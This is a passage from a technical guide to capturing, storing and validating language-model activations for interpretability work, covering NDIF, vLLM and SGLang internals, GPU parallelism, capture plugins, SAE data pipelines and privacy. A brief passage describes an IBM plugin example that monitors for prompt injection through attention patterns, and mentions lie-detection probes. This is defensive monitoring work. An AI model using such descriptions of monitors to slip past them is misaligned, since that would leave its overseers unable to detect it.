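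Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relies on Anthropic's own infrastructure and has remained internal. Its design also assumes that users trust each other. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model, because it is unsafe to let strangers run arbitrary code in the same process. Elhage and colleagues, however, say that several users can share a server because it keeps each connection's saved data separate, but they describe nothing that would stop one user's function from changing weights that a colleague is using.

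### NDIF

NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, offers similar access to outsiders. It keeps one loaded copy of each model and runs many researchers' experiments on it. Researchers write these experiments in nnsight and add `remote=True` to send them to the service.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that, to make sharing safe, NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and gives users no direct access to the weights. Users can still get the effect of adding ΔW to a layer's weight matrix by adding ΔW · x to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input. This doesn't affect anyone else's run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also write that for very large models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF splits the matrices across GPUs, runs the experiment on every part, and gathers the results before returning them.

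In tests on Meta's OPT models, which go up to 66 billion parameters, loading time on a researcher's own cluster node grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF, loading time was negligible because the model was already in memory. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each request, but remote runs were still faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

A second test compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over computers contributed by its users. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment replaced activations, because Petals has to send hidden states to the researcher's computer and back. The test network carried about 60 megabytes per second, so the 268 megabytes in Schmitt-Ulms's example would take more than four seconds each way.

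The choice of models is the main limitation. NDIF's front page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, shows Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, gpt-j-6b and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, and offers to deploy other models on demand. NDIF's *Get Started* mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models and refers users to a status page for the full list. Neither page names GLM-5 or a Kimi model. Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use the publicly funded hardware.

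Anyone who needs another model, or billions of tokens, has to run the model on their own or rented GPUs. For large models, people usually do this with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, built to serve many requests at once. The methods that make these engines fast also make activations harder to capture.

### Prefill, decode and replaying a transcript

An engine handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in the KV cache. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, reading the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache.

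Decode is much slower per token than prefill. To produce one token, an H100 GPU reads about 15 gigabytes of Qwen3-8B's weights from its memory. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes 4.5 milliseconds, so a single request can't exceed about 220 tokens per second. During prefill, the GPU reads the weights once for the whole prompt, so its arithmetic speed is the limit instead. Each token needs about 15 billion operations, so the GPU could in theory process 65,000 tokens per second. Inference engines reduce this difference by decoding many requests together, but they can't eliminate it.

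This makes it fast to replay a finished transcript as a prompt, the method described earlier for capturing activations for generated tokens. Generating a 1,000-token reply for a single request takes at least 4.5 seconds, while reprocessing it as a prompt takes about 15 milliseconds at the GPU's peak rate, or perhaps twice that in practice. Only the second pass needs capture code, so an unmodified engine can generate the replies.

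The replay should use the saved token IDs, because retokenizing the text sometimes splits it differently. Qwen3's chat template also removes the reasoning from earlier replies, so rebuilding the transcript from its messages can leave out tokens that the model processed. If the original run included steering, the replay needs the same steering.

Capture during decode is necessary when something has to happen before the reply is finished, such as stopping a dangerous answer, because a replay would come too late. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a serving system with built-in interpretability functions, describes steering that tests a hidden state at one layer and, if the test succeeds, adds a refusal vector at a later layer in the same pass. Project DMX argues that capture during decode matters for studying reasoning and uncertainty, because these depend on how internal states change as the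 model generates. That argument isn't strong when the analysis happens afterward, since a replay recovers those states.

### Flat batches and split prompts

Suppose three prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens arrive together. Hugging Face's code would pad them to equal length and produce a hidden state of shape [3, 5, 4096]. An inference engine joins them end to end in a flat batch, so the shape is [12, 4096]. It also adds new requests and removes finished ones between steps. If another request is already in decode, its newest token adds one row.

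A simple hook saves all 12 rows without recording which prompt each came from. Taking only the last row gives the last token of the third prompt and misses those of the first two. To separate the prompts, the hook needs the engine's list of boundaries, b, which here is 0, 5, 8, 12. With requests and rows numbered from zero, request i occupies rows b(i) to b(i+1) − 1, so the three last tokens are in rows 4, 7 and 11. vLLM calls this list `query_start_loc` and keeps the request IDs in the same order.

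Engines also split long prompts into chunks, so that one long request doesn't hold up the others or exhaust the memory. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, an 8,192-token prompt passes through the model in four pieces and the hook fires four times. A hook that overwrites its result keeps only the last quarter of the prompt. A hook that saves the last row each time collects four "last tokens", three of them from the middle of the text. To recover the position, the hook has to know c, the number of the request's tokens that the engine had already processed:

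position = c + row − b(i)

Prefix caching causes gaps in the captured activations because, when several prompts begin with the same tokens, the engine can reuse the stored keys and values instead of processing those tokens again. If 1,000 prompts share a 500-token system prompt, the hook may receive the system prompt's hidden states only for the first prompt. Averaging each prompt's captured states would then include the system prompt for the first prompt but not for the other 999. One can switch off prefix caching during the capture or copy the missing states from the first request.

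Duplicate vectors occur when the engine runs short of memory, drops a request's cache and later recomputes it. Storing each vector under its request ID and position removes the duplicates, because the second copy replaces the first.

### Matrices split across GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix in a block across several GPUs. With Qwen3-8B on four GPUs, each GPU holds 8 of the 32 query heads, 2 of the 8 key-value heads and 3,072 of the 12,288 MLP neurons in every block.

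The second half of an MLP needs some care. Let aᵣ be the 3,072 neuron values on GPU r and Dᵣ the matching columns of `down_proj`. The full MLP output is

D₀a₀ + D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + D₃a₃

Each GPU computes one of the four terms. An operation called all-reduce then adds them and gives every GPU the total. A hook that runs before the all-reduce records a vector with all 4,096 coordinates but only one of the four terms. This mistake is easy to miss because the vector has the right shape, and a probe fitted to such vectors may partly work. The attention output has the same problem because it is also a sum of contributions from heads on different GPUs.

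This is what one GPU holds for a batch of T tokens, and how to obtain the full tensor:

| Tensor in Qwen3-8B | On each of four GPUs | Full tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream between blocks | [T, 4096], the same on all four | Take any one copy |
| Queries | [T, 8, 128] | Join the heads |
| Keys, or values | [T, 2, 128] | Join the heads |
| MLP neurons | [T, 3072] | Join the neurons |
| Attention or MLP output before all-reduce | [T, 4096], a partial sum | Add the four |
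| Logits | [T, 37984] | Join the vocabulary entries |

Engines usually compute queries, keys and values with one merged matrix, so each of the four GPUs produces 1,536 numbers per token: 1,024 for queries, 256 for keys and 256 for values. Placing the four outputs side by side gives the expected 6,144 numbers, but in the wrong order. The researcher has to split each GPU's output into queries, keys and values before joining each type across GPUs. With 16 GPUs, there are more GPUs than key-value heads, so engines typically store each of those heads twice, and the researcher also has to drop the duplicates.

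The residual stream is simplest to capture after the all-reduce, when every GPU has the whole vector, so capturing it on all four GPUs would only produce four copies. In vLLM, capturing it also requires adding the two tensors that each block passes on separately. For steering, every GPU must apply the same edit. Otherwise, the GPUs would compute their shares of the next layer from different hidden states, and the all-reduce would add up mismatched results.

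Mixture-of-experts models may also use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different GPUs. A hook inside one expert receives only the tokens that the router sent there, usually in a new order. Here too, it is much easier to capture the residual stream after the experts' outputs are combined.

### Layers on different machines

All-reduce needs a fast connection, so models that span several machines often combine tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which assigns consecutive blocks to different groups of GPUs. With four stages, the first would hold Qwen3-8B's `layers[0]` to `layers[8]`, the second would hold `layers[9]` to `layers[17]`, and so on.

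A hook on `layers[19]` fires only in the third stage. Registering it in another process either raises an error or attaches it to an empty placeholder, where it records nothing. Some software also restarts the numbering at zero in each stage, so block 19 would be `layers[1]` in the third stage. Code that hooks `layers[1]` in every process then records outputs from four different blocks, all with the same shape.

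The stages also work on different batches at the same time, so matching tensors by arrival time would combine layers from different texts. Each record needs the request ID, the token position and the layer's number in the full model.

Data parallelism is easier to handle because it runs several complete copies of the model on different requests. It doesn't itself split tensors, but one has to merge the results by request ID.

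### CUDA graphs

A GPU runs a model as a long series of kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. During decoding, the kernels are so short that launching them takes a large share of the time. With a CUDA graph, the engine records the whole series once, including the memory address of every tensor, and then replays it with a single launch.

*CoRun* (2026), a paper on reproducible inference, reports that engines record graphs for a set of batch sizes and pad smaller batches to the next size up. Graphs suit decode because every request adds one token. Prompts vary too much in length, so engines commonly run prefill in eager mode, launching kernels one by one.

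A replay repeats only the GPU's operations, so a hook, which is Python code that runs on the CPU, runs while the engine is recording, on placeholder data, but not during replays. If the hook tries to copy a tensor to main memory, the engine normally stops with an error. A hook that only keeps a reference to the tensor causes no error, but the reference points to a fixed area of GPU memory that every replay overwrites. The dictionary then appears to contain one saved activation, but its values change with each replay.

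The simplest solution is to switch graphs off, which slows the run only slightly if the capture uses only prefill. Capturing during fast decode requires making the copy part of the graph. While the engine records the graph, a GPU operation copies the tensor into a reserved buffer, and each replay repeats that copy with new data. Between steps, code outside the graph moves the data out of the buffer and discards the padding. For example, if the engine has recorded graphs for batch sizes 8 and 16, it runs 13 requests as a batch of 16, and the last three rows are padding.

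### Four ways to capture from vLLM

**vLLM's built-in extraction**, available since version 0.18.0, builds on its support for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had code to deliver them. Schmitt-Ulms explains that the extraction feature adds a dummy draft model, which makes no guesses and only writes the hidden states it receives into its KV cache. A component called a connector then saves them to a safetensors file with the token IDs, and vLLM returns the file's path in its response.

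Since vLLM manages these hidden states like any other cache entry, split prompts, shared prefixes and interrupted requests need no special treatment. The hidden states do take up extra GPU memory. Qwen3-8B's ordinary cache uses 147 kilobytes per token. Capturing four layers adds 33 kilobytes per token, and capturing all 37 hidden states would add 303 kilobytes.

When introduced, the feature was limited to prompt tokens, worked only on a single machine, and delayed the engine while writing to disk. Faster connectors, some for several machines, were still in development. Schmitt-Ulms, Zhao and colleagues report in *Speculators v0.5.0* that their library for training draft models now uses this feature instead of its own extraction code, which depended on vLLM internals that often changed between versions. Their library needs only the hidden states at a few layers, and interpretability researchers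 with the same need can use the feature as it is.

**vLLM-Lens** is a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute. The researcher adds an option to a normal generation request, and the plugin puts PyTorch hooks into vLLM's worker processes. Each hook uses the batch boundaries to find the rows of requests that include activation capture or steering, so one batch can mix ordinary requests, probes and steered runs. The plugin captures the residual stream only on rank 0 of each tensor-parallel group, but applies steering on every GPU. It moves the activations to main memory with lossless compression and returns them with the reply.

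The vllm-lens plugin works on generated tokens as well as prompts, and it supports tensor, pipeline, expert and data parallelism across several machines. As released, it reads and edits only the residual stream. PyPI's *recent updates for vllm-lens* (2026) lists version 1.0.0, released on 13 March, and version 1.1.0, released on 14 April.

**vLLM Hook**, a plugin from IBM, originally used ordinary PyTorch hooks. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that reserves a fixed buffer for each layer and, by default, copies activations into it as part of vLLM's CUDA graphs. PyTorch hooks remain available, but only in eager mode. Users specify what to capture in a configuration file. The plugin includes workers for hidden states, for queries and keys, and for steering.

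One of the plugin's examples uses queries and keys to monitor for prompt injection, in which text from an outside source is meant to override the user's instructions. For 41 heads in an IBM model, it recomputes attention from the last token's query and treats weak attention to the original instruction as a warning sign. Ko and colleagues claim that capture in v1 adds only a small overhead to decoding, but they give no measurements.

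**DMI** offers the widest choice of tensors. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built it around HookPoint, a module that researchers can insert anywhere in a model's PyTorch code. HookPoint passes its input through unchanged and runs a GPU operation that copies it into a ring buffer, a reserved area of memory that the program overwrites from the start once it is full. Because the copy is a GPU operation, it works inside CUDA graphs. Meanwhile, a CPU thread moves finished copies to main memory and matches them with request IDs and token positions that the CPU prepared before the step.

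Each GPU has its own ring buffer and thread. The GPUs don't exchange captured data during the run, which avoids slowing the model down, but the researcher has to join and add the parts correctly afterwards. Each record includes its GPU's position in the tensor and pipeline arrangement for this purpose.

The speed of the connection between GPU and CPU can still limit DMI. If Qwen3-8B processes 30,000 prompt tokens per second, one layer's hidden states take up 0.25 gigabytes per second, and all 37 sets of hidden states take up 9. A capture 13 times broader, like the one Project DMX made on Qwen3-4B, would need about 118 gigabytes per second, roughly twice what a current PCIe connection can carry. DMI then either slows the model down or drops some requests from the capture, whichever the user chooses. In a deliberately extreme test with 325 capture points, including attention patterns, Yu and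 colleagues measured an overhead of 575% to 726%. A larger buffer delayed the slowdown but didn't prevent it.

| Tool | What it captures | Where the copy happens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in extraction | Hidden states at chosen layers | Dummy draft model's cache | Only prompt tokens when introduced |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | PyTorch hooks | No tensors inside a block |
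| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries and keys | Fixed buffers inside CUDA graphs | No published speed figures for v1 |
| DMI | Most tensors, except patterns hidden by fused attention | Ring buffer inside CUDA graphs | The user has to join the parts from different GPUs |

### Three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

The interpretability company Goodfire needed activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, to train a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified SGLang to capture one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens.

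Goodfire made the job easier with two decisions. It prepared all the texts in advance, including the model's own replies, so the run needed only prefill and could work without CUDA graphs. It also captured the residual stream after the MLP's contribution, where the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results, so it needed no code to join tensors from different GPUs.

Getting the activations to disk without holding up the model took three stages:

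1. During the forward pass, the engine copies the activation into a staging buffer, an area of GPU memory that Goodfire reserved in advance. This is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and afterwards the engine can reuse the original tensor's memory. The engine also puts a small record in a queue, with the buffer's location, details of the batch and a CUDA event, which signals when the copy is complete.
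2. A separate CPU thread takes the next record, waits for its event and copies the activation to pinned main memory. The operating system never moves pinned memory, so the GPU can transfer data to it directly while the model continues.
3. A writer thread splits the flat batch into separate texts, works out each token's position from the chunk offsets, labels the results, compresses them and writes them to disk.

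The first stage needs the event because GPU operations run in the background. Without it, the copying thread could read the staging buffer too early and save half-finished data. The writer was complicated because SGLang fields such as `seq_lens` mean different things in prefill and decode, so code that is correct for one phase can mislabel tokens in the other.

The pipeline reached 14,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, 3 billion tokens take two and a half days. Finishing in about six hours, the figure Goodfire gives, requires ten such machines, or 80 GPUs. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The post doesn't give SGLang's speed without capture, so we can't tell how much capture slows it down.

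The result took up about 33 terabytes after compression, which agrees with the model's width of 7,168:

3,000,000,000 tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 43 terabytes

Compression therefore saved about 23%, or a little under 4 of every 16 bits. This is plausible for lossless compression of bfloat16 numbers, because most of their exponents fall in a narrow range and so compress well. The size also confirms that Goodfire's "3 billion activations" are vectors, not individual numbers.

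The raw data came to only about 200 megabytes per second on each machine, a tiny fraction of what the connection between GPU and CPU can carry. For one layer, the risk was therefore stalling the model during each copy. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on the activations and later extended the same server to steer the model's reasoning during generation.

### How much faster these tools are

vLLM-Lens's own benchmark compares it with other tools on OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2022. On a single GPU, each tool generated 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset and extracted the residual stream at one layer for every token. The tools ran with default settings, and for those that don't choose a batch size automatically, the batch size started at 512 and was halved until the run fit in memory.

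| Compared with | Result for vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times faster |
| nnsight's vLLM version (0.6.3) | 10.6 times faster |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times faster |
| vLLM without any capture | About 20% slower |

The last row is the best estimate of the overhead of capture. The comparisons with Hugging Face and TransformerLens mostly measure how much faster vLLM generates text. vLLM's advantage could be smaller in a study that only replays finished transcripts, because there is no decode phase to speed up. The advantage is probably also larger with OPT-30B than it would be with most current models. OPT-30B's KV cache takes up about 1.4 megabytes per token, nine times as much as Qwen3-8B's, so careful memory management, one of vLLM's strengths, matters more.

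The developers also ran this test themselves, on the cluster they had tuned the plugin for, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results. They separately timed three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, which took just under two minutes on Gemma 3 27B with two GPUs and about four and a half minutes on Kimi K2.5 with 16. The Kimi K2.5 run shows that the plugin works on a trillion-parameter model, but they have no comparison at this scale because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory on several machines.

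Yu and colleagues' tests of DMI instead measure how much each capture method slows down the same engine. With seven capture points per layer on Hugging Face's code, PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60% to the running time, nnsight 54% to 71%, and DMI 0.4% to 6.8%. On vLLM, the original vLLM Hook made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second, because each hook stopped to copy data and prevented CUDA graph replay. IBM's v1 changes this part of the design, so the result shouldn't count against the current version.

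These tests also come from a tool's own developers, and the PyTorch hooks they used paused the model to copy each tensor. Hooks with a staging buffer like Goodfire's would probably do better. Even a 60% slowdown is small compared with the eightfold difference between Hugging Face and vLLM in the OPT-30B test, so for a large job that generates text, the choice of engine is likely to matter more than the choice of hook.

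The comparison with nnsight is the least likely to hold today. In vLLM-Lens's own tests, a then-unreleased version of nnsight was as fast as the vLLM-Lens plugin on one GPU but still 1.9 times slower on four. nnsight has since moved from version 0.6.3 to 0.8.4, so it is worth timing both tools on your own model before choosing one.

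## Storing activations or using them as they are produced

Researchers can save every captured activation vector to disk, feed the vectors straight into training and then discard them (streaming), or keep only a summary computed during the run, such as an average.

Saving is right for small captures and for data that several analyses will reuse. The 1,000 hidden states of the true-or-false study, for example, take up only 8 megabytes. Streaming suits one large training run with settings the researcher has already chosen. Reduction uses by far the fewest resources, but the researcher has to choose the statistic in advance.

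### Disk space or another run

Suppose a researcher wants to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 1.28 billion tokens from Qwen3-8B, using the residual stream after 20 blocks. By the earlier formula, the activations take up 10.5 terabytes at 16 bits per value. One H100 running at 30,000 tokens per second, a bit under half the theoretical peak, produces them in about 12 hours.

If cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and the GPU costs $2.50 per hour, keeping the activations costs $210 a month and producing them again costs $30 per run. Saving them is then cheaper only if it replaces more than seven runs a month. On disks that the lab already owns, saving may cost almost nothing, so it could be cheaper even if it replaces fewer runs.

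Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, reached the opposite conclusion for their suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, but it doesn't at the prices assumed here, and they don't publish the calculation. Their stronger argument is that stored activations let them change the settings and retrain any of the more than 2,000 SAEs they released.

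Storing activations becomes less attractive as the number of layers grows. One run computes all 37 hidden states anyway, but storing them all would cost about $7,800 a month. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training the SAEs for all layers at the same time, which avoids storing the activations.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B by streaming activations. They report that streaming lets a single A100 GPU train SAEs on a model of this size, whereas saving the activations first would need about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second. However, training a second SAE of a different width on the same layer requires generating the same activations again.

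A compromise is to save a small part of the data and train on it repeatedly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept total SAE training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. On Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE with about 32,000 features, trained on 1.28 billion activations counting repeats, came within 0.005 of the best score with 40 million distinct activations, each used 32 times. An SAE four times as wide needed 160 million distinct activations.

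Qwen3-8B showed the same plateau, although they don't list the buffer size it needed. If 40 million is enough there too, the researcher has to store 328 gigabytes, which costs less than $7 a month and takes 22 minutes to generate. The total computation falls by less than the storage, because the SAE still trains on every presentation. With N presentations, U distinct activations, and costs per token of G for generation and T for SAE training, the ratio is

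N(G + T) / (UG + NT)

For Qwen3-8B, G is about 15 billion operations and T is about 1.6 billion for an SAE of this width, so storage falls 32-fold but computation falls only about eightfold.

These results come from single training runs, and the savings depend on the tolerance. In the 640-million-presentation runs, tightening the tolerance to 0.0025 halved the savings for three of four SAE widths. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one type of SAE on Qwen3-8B scored 0.984 on preserving the model's predictions with 5 million activations, against 0.989 with 500 million. But according to the paper's subtitle, such functional similarity doesn't guarantee that the features are reproducible. A small buffer may therefore be enough for reconstruction but not for a claim about a particular feature.

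### Summaries computed during the run

A mean and a covariance matrix need only one pass over the data. Let n be the number of vectors so far, μ their mean and S the sum of their centred outer products, all starting at zero. For each new vector x, the program computes

n′ = n + 1

δ = x − μ

μ′ = μ + δ/n′

S′ = S + δ(x − μ′)ᵀ

At the end, S/(n − 1) is the covariance. To combine the results A and B from two GPUs, let d = μ_B − μ_A and n = n_A + n_B. Then

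μ = μ_A + (n_B/n) · d

S = S_A + S_B + (n_A · n_B/n) · ddᵀ

For one layer of Qwen3-8B, S takes up 67 megabytes at 32 bits, however many tokens the model processes. S is enough for a principal component analysis. If the captured vectors are the normalised inputs of a weight matrix, S can also be used to compute the input statistics C = S/n + μμᵀ, which are not in the checkpoint. Keeping separate means for true and false statements gives a simple linear probe without saving any hidden states.

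A more obvious way to compute the variance is to average x² and subtract the squared mean, but rounding can ruin the result. If a coordinate has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its variance is 0.01, but the two numbers being subtracted are near 1,000,000, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. The running totals also need at least 32 bits. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a counter that adds one at a time stops at 256.

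Garçon's list of the top ten examples per neuron is another running summary. Elhage and colleagues kept the lists for each MLP layer in an object that stayed on the server between batches. Merging lists from different GPUs gives the exact overall top ten, because any example in the overall top ten must also be in the top ten on its own GPU. For Qwen3-8B, the ten lowest values are worth keeping too, because its neurons can have negative activations.

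Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a later version for millions of SAE features and 100 million tokens. For each feature, the jobs kept the K tokens that activated it most and 10K random tokens that activated it. The researchers also wanted each feature's activations on the surrounding tokens, which these lists don't contain. Because Anthropic had saved the model's activations, it could compute these without running the model again.

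### Why SAE training needs shuffled activations

Tokens from the same text have similar activations. Suppose each text has 1,024 tokens and the SAE trains on batches of 4,096 vectors. Without shuffling, each batch comes from only four texts. If the values of interest have a correlation of 0.1 between any two tokens of the same text, the average over such a batch is as noisy as an average over

4,096 / (1 + 1,023 × 0.1) ≈ 40

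independent tokens. Four texts about law then push the SAE towards legal features, and the next four push it somewhere else. Anthropic shuffles its activations so that SAEs don't learn spurious patterns from their order. Shuffling the texts beforehand isn't enough, because the model has to process each text's tokens together.

A shuffle buffer mixes the activations without storing the whole dataset. He and colleagues' version works as follows:

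1. The model processes texts until the buffer is full, and the program shuffles the vectors.
2. The SAE trains on random batches and removes them from the buffer.
3. When half the vectors are gone, the model refills the buffer and the program shuffles old and new vectors together.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives buffer settings for Qwen3-8B-Base. The program keeps 512 random tokens from each text and discards the rest, which wastes some computation but mixes more texts in the buffer. The buffer holds 163,840 tokens, enough for at least 320 texts, and each batch draws 8,192 of them. Because the study uses the MLP input and output of every layer, the buffer would take up 97 gigabytes at 16 bits, compared with 1.3 gigabytes if it stored one hidden state per token.

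It is unclear how thorough the shuffle must be. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in groups of about a million activations and suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but didn't test this. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared batches of 2 and 32 texts in a setting where shuffling was impossible, and found only minor differences. That experiment is weak evidence about training from scratch, because it finetuned SAEs that were already trained, used 25 million tokens, and had no shuffled run for comparison.

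If the activations are already on disk, researchers can shuffle all of them. Anthropic first had each job read the entire dataset and write out its share of the shuffled data, which took days once the dataset reached 100 terabytes. In its newer method, each job reads only its own part, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together form a random hundredth of the data. If that fits in memory, one machine can finish shuffling it; otherwise, another pass divides it again.

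### How Gemma Scope handled its data

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations for the original Gemma Scope. They stored the activations as 32-bit numbers, so 8 billion tokens at one capture point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes. They wrote them as raw bytes to files of 10 to 20 gibibytes and left out start, end and padding tokens.

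Reading the data was harder than storing it. SAEs are so small that each training step finishes quickly, and training just one without waiting for data required reading more than a gibibyte per second. Ten jobs reading the same files separately would have needed ten times as much. Lieberum and colleagues therefore set up servers that read the data once for many jobs. Each server handled one continuous part of the dataset and kept a buffer of batches, replacing the oldest as it read new ones. Jobs that fell behind could get the batches they missed when the server went through the data again. As a result, different SAEs didn't always see the same data in the same order, which slightly weakens comparisons between them.

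In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the suite to Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They kept the shuffling method and trained their SAEs for chat models on replies that the models had generated. Their paper gives no storage total, but Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) puts it at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times the earlier total. Some models in the new suite read several layers at once, which multiplies the data in each batch by the number of layers and requires the shuffle to keep each token's vectors from those layers together.

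### File layout and precision

Files of around 15 gibibytes are a reasonable compromise between many small files, which are slow to open and list, and one enormous file, which is awkward to copy and to read in parallel. Each 15-gibibyte file holds about two million hidden states from Qwen3-8B. If all rows have the same width, a program can fetch any single vector, just as it can fetch a single row of a weight matrix.

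Storing each layer separately makes it easier to read one layer at a time. vLLM's built-in extraction writes one safetensors file per request, and Schmitt-Ulms gives the shape of its hidden states as [tokens, layers, width]. Each token's layers are therefore stored together, so a program that needs one layer out of four has to skip through the file or read all of it. For a million prompts, it would be worth repacking these files by layer once.

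Lossless compression returns exactly the same numbers but saves little, about 23% in Goodfire's capture. Lower precision saves a fixed half or three quarters compared with 32 bits, at the price of rounding. The table shows two coordinates of a vector whose largest coordinate is 1,000:

| Format | Bytes | 100.3 becomes | 2.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 4 | 100.3 | 2.7 |
| float16 | 2 | 100.3125 | 2.6992 |
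| bfloat16 | 2 | 100.5 | 2.7031 |
| 8-bit float (E4M3) | 1 | 104 | 2.75 |
| 8-bit integer with one scale factor | 1 | 102.4 | 0 |

Float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but can't represent values above 65,504, which some models' activations exceed. The 8-bit float has a maximum of 448, so the coordinate of 1,000 would need a scale factor. In the last row, the scale factor is 1,000/127, or about 7.9, and every coordinate smaller than half of that becomes zero. A single outlier can therefore turn most of a vector's coordinates into zeros. Giving each coordinate its own scale factor, computed over many tokens, reduces this loss.

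Qwen3-8B normally runs in bfloat16, so saving its hidden states in that format adds no error. Saving them at 32 bits doubles the file size without adding precision. People sometimes save at 32 bits by accident because NumPy has no bfloat16 type. The Kempner Institute guide suggests either converting to 32 bits or using PyTorch's own file format, which keeps the original 16 bits.

16-bit precision is probably enough for training SAEs. He et al. used bfloat16 throughout and cite Gemma Scope as evidence that it performs about as well as 32 bits. That evidence is indirect, because Gemma Scope trained all its SAEs at 32 bits and changed the precision only when running the finished SAEs. Neither study tests 8-bit storage, so it would be sensible to train on a small sample in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats before adopting it.

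### What to record with the activations

A file of raw numbers is useless if nobody knows where they came from. These details should go with every capture:

| What to record | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| Model revision | The commit hash, since files under one model name can change |
| Tokeniser and chat template | Their versions, and whether thinking mode was on |
| Exact token IDs | Tokenising the text again may split it differently |
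| Text ID and position | After shuffling, nothing else links a vector to its context |
| Layer | "After 20 blocks, `layers[19]`" |
| Capture point | "Block output, before any normalisation" |
| Precision | Both for the model's computation and for storage |
| Software versions | PyTorch, the capture library and the attention implementation |
| Exclusions and changes | Removed tokens, rescaling, steering |

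The text ID, position and token ID together take up about 16 bytes per vector, or 0.2% of the size of a hidden state. The rest of the metadata can go in one small file for the whole capture.

"Layer 20" alone is ambiguous because *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for Qwen models, numbers the layers of Qwen3-8B-Base from 1 to 36, while Gemma Scope starts at 0. Filtering details are also easy to leave out. Qwen-Scope removes activations with unusually large norms but doesn't state the threshold, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had to try cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm to evaluate Qwen-Scope's SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists its layer, capture point and precision, along with exact version numbers for Python, PyTorch and three other libraries.

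### Activations from private text

If the prompts contain medical records or private conversations, the activations need the same protection as the prompts. Anyone with the tokeniser can decode the saved token IDs back into text. Removing the IDs doesn't make the vectors anonymous, because each vector at entry 0 of the hidden states is a row of the public embedding matrix, and looking it up reveals the token. Recovering tokens from deeper layers takes more work, and a later section covers it.

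The same access rules, encryption and deletion dates should therefore apply to activation files, temporary buffers and backups. Top-ten lists need protection too, since they point to specific passages and are often displayed with the surrounding words. If a patient withdraws consent, the researcher has to find every vector from that patient's records, which is only practical if the vectors keep their text IDs after shuffling.

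## Testing that the extracted tensors are correct

Most of the faults described so far, such as an off-by-one layer index or a partial sum from one GPU, produce tensors with the right shape and plausible values. Five tests on a few short prompts find most of these faults within minutes. The tests are worth running before any large capture and again after a software upgrade.

### Five tests, in order

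The token IDs should be compared before the activations, because some inference engines change the prompt without warning. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with Hugging Face's Transformers and found that Ollama added a start token even in its "raw" mode. Removing the token raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of school maths problems by 8.3 percentage points. The extra token would also shift every position in a capture by one.

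The first test compares the logits with those of a reference implementation, usually the plain Hugging Face model without hooks. It's best to convert both sets to log-probabilities, because centring the unembedding can change the logits but not the log-probabilities. This test detects wrong weights, wrong configuration values and hooks that accidentally alter the run. It doesn't detect a hook in the wrong place, because such a hook copies the wrong tensor without changing the output.

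If the logits differ slightly, running both versions at 32 bits shows whether rounding is the cause. Rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller at 32 bits than in bfloat16, while the error from a missing gain stays as large as before. Qwen3-8B takes up 33 gigabytes at 32 bits, so the test is practical on one large GPU.

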